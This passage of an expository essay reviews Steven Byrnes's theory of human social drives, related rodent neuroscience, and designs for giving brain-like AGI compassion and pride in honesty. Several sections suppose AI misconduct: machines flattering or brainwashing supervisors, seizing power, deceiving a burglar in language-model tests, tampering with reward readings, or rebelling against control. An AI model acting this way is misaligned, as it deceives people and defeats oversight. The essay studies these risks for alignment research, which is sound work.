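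This lets the reward function respond to a thought. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) shows why this matters with a hypothetical brain that punishes only the sight of a spider. Someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. The brain avoids this problem if the predictor also makes the thought of a nearby spider unpleasant.

There is decent evidence for such predictors. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody received a shock, but the square still made the volunteers sweat and increased activity in the left amygdala, so a verbal warning was enough to link an arbitrary symbol to an innate reaction.

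A predictor can also learn the wrong association. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the predictor might connect the fear with the singer. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

### Reading another person's feelings

Reactions to spiders are easier to explain than reactions to people, because a detector can react to a face but not to what the other person feels. Byrnes's answer relies on the brain having already learned to recognise its own feelings.

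Suppose Zoe is a tyrannical boss. When she walks in, her employee's brain makes two predictions about stress. One, based on the sight of Zoe, is that talking to her will be stressful. The other comes from the part of the cortex that represents bodily feelings, where a predictor has learned the seemingly trivial fact that feeling stressed goes with being stressed.

Byrnes proposes that Zoe's face switches on the conspecific flag, which makes the employee stop attending to their own body for a fraction of a second. The representation of bodily feelings then settles on whatever best fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. If she looks anxious, the second predictor signals stress. Because the flag is on, the hypothalamus and brainstem can attribute the stress to Zoe, not the employee. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster than ordinary empathy and need not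 be kind, since noticing a rival's misery can be enjoyable.

The predictor must not learn at that moment, or it would gradually stop responding to Zoe's stress, just as the critic in the earlier example stopped responding to other people's burns. Byrnes supposes that learning stops whenever attention shifts away from the body.

He also thinks the method works only for feelings. Innate circuits have signals for pain, pleasure and a racing heart, but if the employee imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the circuits can't use that information because they have no signal for saxophones.

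The closest measurements come from rats. In 2019, Maria Carrillo, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues found neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat get a shock. The same laboratory then let rats choose between two levers that delivered food. When a rat's preferred lever also began to shock its neighbour, many rats switched to the other one. This switching stopped when the researchers temporarily shut down the anterior cingulate cortex. Byrnes had guessed that the second predictor is in that area or the nearby medial prefrontal cortex. The experiments show that another animal's pain can work like a punishment, but they didn't test for a lapse of attention or a pause in learning.

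### One circuit and four rewards

Byrnes combines the signal about the other person's feelings with two more. One is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The other is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version of his "compassion / spite circuit" is

reward = friendship × the other person's pleasure × arousal

Suppose a friendly neighbour is upset, with friendship at 1, pleasure at −3 and arousal at 1. The reward is −3, so the sight is unpleasant. If the upset person is a friendly boss, more is at stake, so arousal is 2 and the reward is −6. If the neighbour is an enemy, friendship is −1 and the reward is +3.

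The circuit has no input for what the other person is thinking about. But Byrnes points out that it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns round or says "hey", and at those moments the person is nearly always thinking about you. Their pleasure is then mostly pleasure in you or in what you are doing. So the circuit also teaches people to want to be liked, and Byrnes names its rewards according to the situation:

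| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

In Byrnes's theory, one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, but their relative strength in a person depends on what usually triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to voices across the room will mostly learn to want approval. This is plausible, but it also lets the theory fit almost any combination of traits, including the clinical cases in which the two drives differ in strength.

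Sympathy Reward also has an obvious weakness, because a person can stop feeling bad about a friend's suffering without helping, either by looking away or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or isn't really a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away. He thinks they keep looking partly because they enjoy the thought of others seeing them as compassionate.

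### Pride and self-image

On this account, pride develops in the same way as fear of an unseen spider. A child feels good when her father watches her draw and smiles. Her predictors learn to respond to the idea of his smile, so she can then enjoy drawing well when she is alone. Over the years, imagined approval from many people develops into an idea of the kind of person she wants to be.

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain long-term plans in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being one. He thinks she keeps going because her plan makes her proud today. He also thinks Approval Reward explains why people can want sweets but wish they didn't. The craving comes from other drives, and the wish reflects what the people they admire would think.

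Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways to become proud of something in particular. Bob might become a wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he might love wine, which makes him admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes doesn't yet fully understand how the second way works.

A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) pointed out that wanting approval might make people obey a rule, but it doesn't explain why anyone first punished others for breaking one. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters, one of whom wants pizza and the other sushi. Each is an obstacle to the other, so each starts to see the other more as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about what they care about, so someone who wants to impress an honest friend can do so by getting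 angry at a liar. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out how the first quarrel changes the friend-or-enemy signal, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the neurons that carry it.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the empathetic simulation, but he regards the four rewards as speculative and oversimplified. He also keeps revising them. He used to think people crave approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it, but now thinks the craving depends on how much seems to be at stake. In June 2026 he withdrew most of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier account of admiration.

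### Experiments on social behaviour in mice

Experiments in mice show that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control social behaviour. Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues reported in 2011 that stimulating one part of the hypothalamus made male mice attack females, castrated males and even an inflated glove. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a different group of cells there in males that would normally attack pups, and the males groomed the pups instead. Katherine Tschida, Richard Mooney and colleagues found in 2019 that silencing certain neurons in the brainstem stopped male mice from making courtship calls, although they still courted females.

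These could all be fixed reactions, whereas a drive should make an animal learn new ways to get what it wants. In 2016, Annegret Falkner, Lin and colleagues found behavior closer to a drive. Male mice learned to poke their noses into a port to gain access to a weaker male they could attack, and neurons in the attack area became active before the poke. Byrnes had not found evidence of flexible spite in rodents. This result comes close, but a mouse that wants to fight may not want its opponent to suffer.

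To study the need for company, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then filmed ten-minute reunions (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*). The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent together afterwards, much as a longer fast leads to a bigger meal. After five days apart, an hour of company was enough to satisfy the need.

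The team recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, using tiny microscopes attached to the heads of freely moving mice. One group of neurons was active when a mouse was alone and fell quiet when its companion returned. A second group did the reverse, and most of its cells were of a type that inhibits other neurons. Some of them connected directly to the first group.

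The researchers then used light to switch the two groups on or off. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. Mice also avoided a chamber where these neurons were activated, which suggests the activity was unpleasant. Silencing the isolation neurons weakened the response to reunion. Activating the reunion neurons made lonely mice less eager for company, and mice preferred a chamber where those neurons were activated. But silencing the reunion neurons had no clear effect, perhaps because the method missed some of them or because something else also satisfies the need for company.

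Loneliness in mice depended heavily on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider became as lonely as mice housed alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth partly relieved the loneliness, but an unlined tunnel had no effect. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons. In a second strain of mice, isolation produced no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

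This is the clearest example so far of the kind of social drive Byrnes describes. A crude sensor responds to soft contact, specific cells in the hypothalamus make isolation unpleasant, and reunion triggers dopamine release in a reward-related brain area. The sensor is also easy to trigger falsely, since touching a piece of cloth can substitute for touching a sister.

But the circuit does not show how compassion works, because a mouse can want company without caring how its companion feels. Byrnes treats loneliness as a separate drive. He had guessed that his conspecific flag might lie in the same region, but the reunion neurons are not that flag. It should respond to any mouse, and these neurons responded to reunion with a cagemate but not to a strange female, a castrated male or a pup.

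In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth among another strain helped that strain and not their own. These results fit a friend-or-enemy signal that depends on experience. But Byrnes notes that a simpler drive, such as enjoying another rat's happy squeaks, might explain this helping.

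### Other accounts of social emotion

Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that one circuit does so much. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) argues that pride, shame and guilt are separate adaptations to different problems. Pride motivates people to achieve things that others value, shame limits the damage when discrediting information gets out, and guilt leads people to make up for undervaluing someone who matters. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology adds that pride also leads people to advertise their achievements and take advantage of the higher standing that follows.

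In 2016, Daniel Sznycer and colleagues asked people in the United States, India and Israel how ashamed they would be of various acts. Their answers closely matched how badly other people said they would think of someone who did those things. A specialised shame system, as Sznycer proposes, would produce that result, but so would Approval Reward, because children have many chances to learn what people disapprove of. An injury or drug that abolished shame but left pride intact would favour Sznycer's view. If he is right, engineers would have several mechanisms to copy instead of one.

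The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in the other direction, arguing that the brain constructs emotions such as shame from general bodily feelings and from concepts that people learn from their culture. She and her colleagues cite reviews of brain-imaging studies that find no region dedicated to any one emotion. Imaging is a poor test of Byrnes's theory, though, because it can hardly detect small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. The two views also overlap, since Byrnes's circuit contains only pleasure, arousal and friendship, and he warns that everyday words for emotions never match brainstem signals exactly.

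Beren Millidge's proposal that empathy needs no special circuit is simpler than any of these. In his reply, *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes gives the example that tofu and feta look alike, yet people easily learn to love one and hate the other. The finding that rats avoided shocking a neighbour can't show which theory is right, because both predict some discomfort at another's pain. Following such rats for months would be more informative, because it would show whether the response fades.

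Researchers also disagree about whether the brain is a reinforcement learner at all. The best evidence that it is one comes from dopamine. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described monkeys whose dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, didn't respond when a signal had predicted it, and fired less than usual when predicted juice failed to come. The error δ in the textbook formula behaves the same way. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine instead helps animals look back from a reward to its likely cause, and reported results in mice that didn't seem to fit the textbook formula. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues later showed that a learner using that formula could produce results of this kind if it had a suitable internal description of the task.

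Karl Friston's theory of active inference explains behavior without reward. In his account, animals act to make their sensations match what they expect, and they have evolved to expect to be warm and well fed. If he is right, Byrnes's drives would have to take the form of expectations. The grounding problem would remain, because the genome would still have to connect the expectation of being liked to a learned concept of LeCun.

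### What would test the sketch

Byrnes suggests starting with a known detector, such as one for faces, and tracing where its signals go. Any cell group that receives them is a candidate for the conspecific flag. He expects the friend-or-enemy signal to consist of two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do.

If researchers find those groups, they could test them in the two-lever rat experiment. Activating the enemy cells should make a rat stop avoiding the lever that shocks its neighbour, and perhaps even prefer it. If the rat only attacked the neighbour through the bars, the cells would control fighting but not necessarily spite. Byrnes also weakly predicts that people who are hard to excite, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

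A connectome, a map of every neuron in a piece of brain and every connection between them, would narrow the search. Laboratories have mapped whole fly brains, and the map published in 2024 has about 139,000 neurons. The largest mammalian connectomes published by 2025 each cover about a cubic millimetre. MICrONS, a US government programme that cost roughly $100 million, mapped a piece of mouse visual cortex with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A team from Harvard and Google mapped a similar amount of human temporal cortex, but neither piece includes any hypothalamus.

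In 2023, Harvard, Google and other institutions began a five-year, $33 million project to map 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus. The mouse hypothalamus is about that size, so a similar project that began now could plausibly finish in the early 2030s. It might cost more than $33 million, because people still have to correct many of the computer's mistakes in tracing neurons. A 2023 report for the research charity Wellcome estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost billions of dollars, and the hypothalamus's share of that would be a few hundred million.

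The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, several hundred times the size of the mouse's and about eight times the size of a whole mouse brain. At the Harvard project's price, mapping it would cost over $10 billion. E11 Bio, a non-profit that Marblestone's organisation helped set up, labels neurons with molecular barcodes so that computers make fewer mistakes, and hopes to make mapping about a hundred times cheaper. If it succeeds, mapping a human hypothalamus might cost a few hundred million dollars, which one rich donor could afford. Byrnes thinks that, with enough funding, researchers could map a whole mouse brain within years rather than decades, and possibly a human brain well before AGI.

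Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out much of what the hypothalamus does. Its cells release many small proteins called neuropeptides, including oxytocin, which can drift to neurons that the releasing cells aren't wired to. Scientists have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but its neuropeptide signals weren't mapped until 2023, when Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found a network much denser than the wired one. For the human hypothalamus, researchers would need to know which cells release each neuropeptide and which can detect it. They would still have to find out what makes those cells fire when someone sees a friend in pain.

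## Designs for giving machines social drives, and their tests

Engineers might be able to build a social drive without knowing everything about the cells that produce it in people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes proposes copying only some of the human drives. Spite, bloodlust and the craving for status could be left out, and the simplest way to remove spite would be to set the friend-or-enemy signal permanently to "friend" for everyone. He thinks such a machine could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims would give it enough reason to.

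Leaving out an emotion could have side effects, though. In Byrnes's theory, people recognise a feeling in someone else by briefly representing it in themselves, so a machine that never felt spite might fail to notice it in others. Jealousy and the sense of fairness might also grow from the same innate reactions, in which case removing one would weaken the other. Developers might therefore have to keep some unpleasant emotions, either at very low strength or only during training.

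### Three ingredients

In this design, the machine needs concepts of human feelings, labelled so that the reward function can read them. It must use these concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person, and the resulting thoughts must produce reward.

Developers could get labelled concepts by imitating biology and giving the machine feelings of its own. The innate code would produce those feelings and could therefore label them, and the machine would learn to recognise the same feelings in people. Developers could instead let the machine watch videos until it formed its own concept of, say, embarrassment, then find and label that concept using interpretability, which means working out what the activity inside a trained network represents. They could also try to write the concept by hand. Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, because listing the emotions is easy but the machine would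 still have to learn the hard part, which is how embarrassment relates to blushing, dropped trays and job interviews. He leans towards interpretability.

Language models suggest that the concepts would form. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several models with people on standard psychological tests. The models were strong at interpreting emotions in complicated social situations, but scored well below people on a questionnaire about sharing others' feelings. The questionnaire result is weak evidence because it relies on the models' reports about their own feelings. The other tests suggest that a machine can learn a good deal about emotions from human records without first having innate ones.

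A machine could understand grief perfectly yet never think about it while planning a factory. Byrnes sees no way to make it use what it knows except by imitating biology. Engineers can already build detectors for faces and voices. These would direct the machine's attention to people, and a small reward for attending to them would keep it there.

He also sees only a biological way to produce the rewards. Videos of people could teach the machine sympathy, but approval requires someone who reacts to the machine itself. In his example, the machine solves a problem for a person, who then says "great!" Unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire, developers could use a video classifier to decide whose approval counts.

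Training through live conversation would be slow. Byrnes has suggested that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a brain, so that 20 years of experience would take about a week. If training also required 2,000 hours of conversation, that would take 12 weeks, even around the clock. A rival who skipped it would finish 11 weeks earlier. Byrnes would therefore use videos for as much of the training as possible.

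### What each reward would do alone

A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximise pleasure whether or not people agreed. It might drug everyone, or replace people with something that could feel more pleasure using the same resources. Byrnes would prefer a future in which people can choose ordinary lives or adventures.

Approval Reward works against this, because most people think badly of anyone who drugs them. By itself, Approval Reward could produce a machine that takes pride in being honest and respectful, but it could equally produce a flatterer or a machine that, given enough power, alters people's brains so that they adore it.

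Combining the two rewards raises the question of how strong each should be. Suppose the machine scores a plan as

k × pleasure + pride

where k is the strength of sympathy. Drugging everyone gives 10 units of pleasure and −8 of pride, while helping people with their own projects gives 3 and 2. The scores are 10k − 8 and 3k + 2, so the machine helps as long as k is below about 1.4. Byrnes makes the optimistic argument in general terms. Very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else, so some setting in between should work.

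He admits that nobody knows the right setting, and it might not stay right. A machine that invents a drug giving 100 units of pleasure instead of 10 will help only if k is below about 0.1. A strength that was safe in the laboratory could become dangerous once the machine had better technology, unless pride ruled out some plans instead of just lowering their scores.

A machine that respected social norms might change them little by little until drugging people seemed normal. Byrnes once feared this was unavoidable. He now thinks a machine proud of respecting people could notice the gradual change and object to it. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could look ahead.

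### Two routes to pride in honesty

Much therefore depends on what the machine is proud of. A wine connoisseur's pride can come from having friends who admire connoisseurs, which Byrnes calls "person-first", or from loving wine, which he calls "desire-first".

Suppose developers take the person-first route and make the machine want the approval of a scrupulous man called Hugh. They can't choose which of his preferences the machine will learn from. Hugh looks pleased whenever he approves of something, but only some of those occasions involve honesty. The machine would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because how it comes across predicts his immediate reaction. Stopping the training early wouldn't solve this.

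The desire-first route would begin with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. The machine would enjoy people who explain things clearly, come to admire them, and take pride in being clear and truthful itself, even when its audience disliked the truth. Byrnes thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty.

He also suspects that a person's enthusiasm for a subject carries over into their sense of how others feel about it, which makes sharing the subject rewarding. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people have the same tastes, which a clever machine would soon correct. He now leans towards thinking that no false belief is involved, in which case the effect could survive in a very intelligent machine, but he hasn't worked out the details.

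The evidence for this route is thin, consisting mostly of Byrnes's reflections on himself and his impression of other people who do similar work. Many curious people lie, and someone who hates being confused may not mind confusing others. Psychologists could test the idea with a game in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but a group's average report shows how much its members lie. If people who especially dislike confusion reported more honestly, the desire-first route would look more plausible. Byrnes plans to search personality research for signs of how innate drives of different strengths produce different adults.

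### Agents that feel each other's hunger

Nobody has built the full design, but researchers have tested simple agents whose rewards depend on another agent's state. The first task in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) is based on experiments in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and on each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that has no other way to get food. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry on each step. Discomfort is set at 3.00 for a hungry agent and 0.05 for a well-fed one, and the agent with the food earns reward by reducing its discomfort.

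Some agents cared only about their own discomfort. Others also had half of their partner's discomfort added to their own, an arrangement called homeostatic coupling. When the agent with the food is well fed and its partner is hungry, the expected discomfort on the next step is:

| What counts as discomfort | Eat | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hunger | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own hunger plus half its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

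Uncoupled agents rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Coupled agents passed it often, and those that could also see their partner's state passed it more selectively. Two further tasks, in which the agents had to move around to fetch and deliver food, gave the same basic result. But the researchers had built concern for the partner into the reward, so it is not very surprising that the agents' behaviour showed it.

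A further experiment, more relevant to symbol grounding, gave each agent an "expression" made up of five numbers that depended on its energy level. The agent with the food learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same rule to read its partner. In a corridor where it had to carry food to the partner, coupled pairs that observed the partner and also used this rule survived for 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Pairs without coupling lasted about 350 steps. When the researchers left the rule untrained, the coupled pairs lasted 1,100 to 1,200 steps.

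This resembles Byrnes's idea that people recognise others' feelings through their own. But it worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A machine in a data centre doesn't blush or cry, so it would have little of its own to compare with a human face. This is a reason to instead find and label the concepts it has learned from videos.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with a hand-written program simple enough to inspect at every step. Coupled agents fetched food, carried it along a corridor and handed it over on the ninth step. They stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or replaced the partner's energy reading with an incorrect one. Helping left the helper with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, and its partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal made living and moving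 use more energy, no coupling strength Sanyal tried rescued the partner, so an agent can have the right motive and still fail to help.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses Yoshida and Man's result to support a broader argument that machines with vulnerable bodies would be more likely to care about others. However, the experiments don't show that the agent's own vulnerability is necessary, and a machine could have a reward for other people's welfare without having any hunger of its own. Vulnerability would also give the machine a reason to secure its own power supply, which is the problem with LeCun's robot.

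### Training a network to treat others like itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to change a model's internal activity directly. They gave language models pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model plans to steal something and needs to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans the theft and the model needs to suggest a room to him. Training reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, without ever rewarding an honest answer.

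In the main test, the model competes with a burglar called Bob for an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. The researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with a cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With an instruction to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
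| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect carried over unevenly to other stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but the smallest still deceived him 99.7% of the time. All three still distinguished Bob's beliefs from their own knowledge with at least 95% accuracy. The larger models' scores on a general ability test fell slightly.

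The drop in deception is large, but the training prompts were very similar to the main test. A model that has learned to answer Bob, the burglar, as if he were itself will tell him where the valuables are, which is honest but not especially kind or wise. Most people would want a machine to mislead a burglar, or at least refuse to help him.

The researchers also trained a simple agent that earned reward by luring another agent into a trap. With overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for luring remained. This bears on Byrnes's objection to Millidge, that learning will wear away any empathy the reward function doesn't support. The empathy-like behaviour lasted, but the researchers kept applying the overlap training. A better test would be to stop the overlap training, leave the reward for luring in place, and see whether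 the deception returned.

### Whom the machine counts as a person

A machine with social drives could overlook people, or care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed. Humans disagree about such cases too. Someone may think of bees as little automatons until a friend starts to worry about bees. Byrnes speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the Near East until around 1300–800 BC, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols.

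On the optimistic view, engineers can choose the detectors. Byrnes would tune them to people and not to animals, and rely on people's wishes to protect animals. He thinks most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would therefore have little protection whenever treating them well did require a sacrifice.

A more pessimistic view is that good detectors won't be enough, because the machine could escape the discomfort of sympathy by deciding, as people sometimes do, that the sufferers aren't people. It will also have to care about people it never sees or hears.

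In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. He suggests that the brain learns what counts as a person only while a face, voice or touch is present. At other times this learned sense keeps working but doesn't change, so people still care about those who are out of sight.

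Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to do without face and voice detectors. Their system treats something as an agent if it can predict the thing's movements by adapting its own way of choosing actions. It started with what another program had learned from collecting food on a 15-by-15 grid. It then watched an agent heading for a corner and a decoy wandering at random, and had to distinguish the purposeful movements from the random ones. After 35 rounds, its imitation of the agent performed almost as well as the agent itself.

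The test had one real agent, one easy decoy and no hidden information. Even a perfect version would detect the pursuit of goals, which isn't quite what matters, so it might include a chess program and leave out a person in a coma.

### Honesty with nobody to enforce it

People usually keep promises and follow norms among others who can punish them, but a superintelligence might not have to worry about punishment. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A machine that was practically impossible to catch might have no such thought to hold it back. He also points out that people with unchecked power often behave terribly.

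On the other side, Byrnes notes that people can care how a cartoon character or Jesus would judge them. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this sort of pride gives no motive to seize power. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable, since Lee's government detained political opponents without trial, and Byrnes grants that Lee's power was not absolute.

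Byrnes notices that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying someone when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about avoiding disapproval. This matters because a callous machine that merely feared getting caught would wait to act until it had an excellent plan. Byrnes now thinks that some kinds of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set up the drives correctly.

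The food-sharing experiments offer a little support. The partner could neither reward nor punish the agent that had the food. Coupled agents helped anyway, because their own reward depended on their partner's state. But they couldn't tamper with the reading of that state, whereas a superintelligence might. Researchers could repeat the experiment with an agent that can either feed its partner or change the reading.

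### Updating values or freezing them

Suppose the reward function learns what happiness is from examples of smiling people, and somebody later invents an implant that makes people smile. If the reward function keeps learning from smiles, it will count people with the implant as happy. If developers freeze it before the implant appears, it will avoid that mistake, but the machine's concepts will keep changing. After years of new discoveries, the pattern that once meant "happy person" may mean something else, or fail to apply to new kinds of people.

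A similar dilemma arises for moral beliefs. If developers permanently fix the belief that torture is bad, they prevent some kinds of moral progress, and the rule may fail in unfamiliar situations. If they don't, they can't be sure what the machine will eventually think about torture.

Byrnes used to alternate between rejecting plans because they updated a machine's values and rejecting plans because they froze them. He now leans towards continued updating, since human societies already live with it, and he hopes that a machine with foresight would protect the values that mattered to it. He would also use the machine only as an adviser at first, so that it could study new technologies before anyone built them. But thinking alone could change its concepts, much as philosophical arguments change people's.

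The comparison with human societies is only partly reassuring, because people's values usually take years to change, which gives others time to object. A single machine that thinks much faster than people could go through many such changes before anyone noticed. Selective freezing, as in Byrnes's account of compassion, seems more promising than freezing everything or nothing, but nobody has shown how to choose what to freeze.

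### Rewarding obedience instead

Many people would rather build a machine that simply helps its supervisor and accepts correction, a property that AI safety researchers call corrigibility. Byrnes sketched a design for this in 2021. The machine would score each plan both on its assigned goal and on whether "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" is essential, because a machine that only had to ensure people ended up in control could seize power now and give it back later.

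Even so, in 2026 he rates obedience below his favourite design, a machine that wants to work out the truth and share it even with people who don't want to hear it. He would ask this machine how to protect the world from other, uncontrolled superintelligences, which he expects within months or a year or two of the first brain-like AGI. An obedient machine would help people with whatever they were already doing, and very few people would be working on that protection.

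He also thinks obedience would be harder to build. A machine rewarded for its supervisor's immediate approval becomes a flatterer, and one that wants eventual approval has a reason to brainwash the supervisor. A machine that takes pride in being helpful in the ordinary sense may politely drop the subject when its supervisor is making a disastrous mistake.

Byrnes's ranking depends heavily on his view that time will be very short. If progress were slower, an obedient machine could be more useful, because people would have time to check its work on smaller problems. His truth-seeking machine also has serious weaknesses. People might ignore its advice, or find it so persuasive that they believe it even when it is wrong. If it cared too much about the future, it might stop advising and take control. He calls this his favourite plan but says he hates it and expects it to fail.

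A reader of Byrnes's notes proposed making machines averse to risk, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such a machine would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with the example of a machine that fears a rival superintelligence and has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully. Honest advice protects the machine only if people follow it and it works, so rebelling is no riskier unless the chance of both is above 50%. A machine that cares mainly about the payment can earn it by giving advice that pleases people but doesn't work.

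### Whether it could be ready in time

The design is far from being code. Researchers still have to work out how enthusiasm leaks into social reward, how strong each drive should be, and how to test a machine without giving it a chance to do harm. Few people work on these problems. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that neuroscientists interested in AI mostly study how rewards train the cortex and pay almost no attention to the rewards themselves. He spent years studying how human social drives might work before spending four months on how to put them into a machine.

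A partial copy of the human social circuitry might be enough, since Byrnes has suggested that 20% of it might account for 80% of human social behaviour. But the machine would then differ from every known person, so developers couldn't assume it would behave like one. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience together produce values, which nobody has written.

Developers might be willing to use a finished design. Byrnes finds that the idea of humanlike social instincts is easy to explain and appeals even to some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He says most groups trying to build something close to brain-like AGI dismiss the danger of extinction or think it is easy to avoid, but they could still want a kind machine. A machine that insists on unwelcome truths would be harder to sell, as the popularity of the flattering ChatGPT suggests. Competition might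 also favour companies that made their machines a little more selfish.

A half-understood social drive could be worse than none, because an indifferent machine might kill people, but one with a distorted interest in them could keep them alive in terrible conditions. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes a simple agent that gives one weight to its own outcomes and another to someone else's. Changing the second weight from positive to negative turns sympathy into spite, so that the agent values the other's loss.

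Such an error has happened with a much less dangerous reward. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a bug had reversed the sign of a reward while they were training a language model. The people rating its output had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce such text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

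Byrnes thinks that publishing research on social drives would still reduce the risk of such outcomes, though he accepts that reasonable people disagree. Without such research, he expects programmers to add some crude social reward anyway, such as one for smiling faces. This is a good reason to do the research, but not to install an unfinished drive in a powerful machine. Developers could first try rough versions in weak agents, using a signal that can't become negative.

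Studying the drives before the cortex's learning method seems safer. If people can be intelligent without much compassion, learning how compassion works shouldn't make AGI arrive much sooner, whereas a discovery about the cortex could. But work on the hypothalamus could also uncover the training signals that Marblestone thinks make the brain learn so well, and explaining how a reward attaches to a thought might require details of the learning method. Byrnes says he would probably leave such details out of what he publishes.

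Most groups working towards brain-like AGI, including his own institute, are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly, so once one of them understood the cortex, the others soon would too. Brain mapping has also begun with the riskier half, since the big mammalian projects map the cortex and hippocampus, which are parts of the Learning Subsystem, and leave out the hypothalamus.
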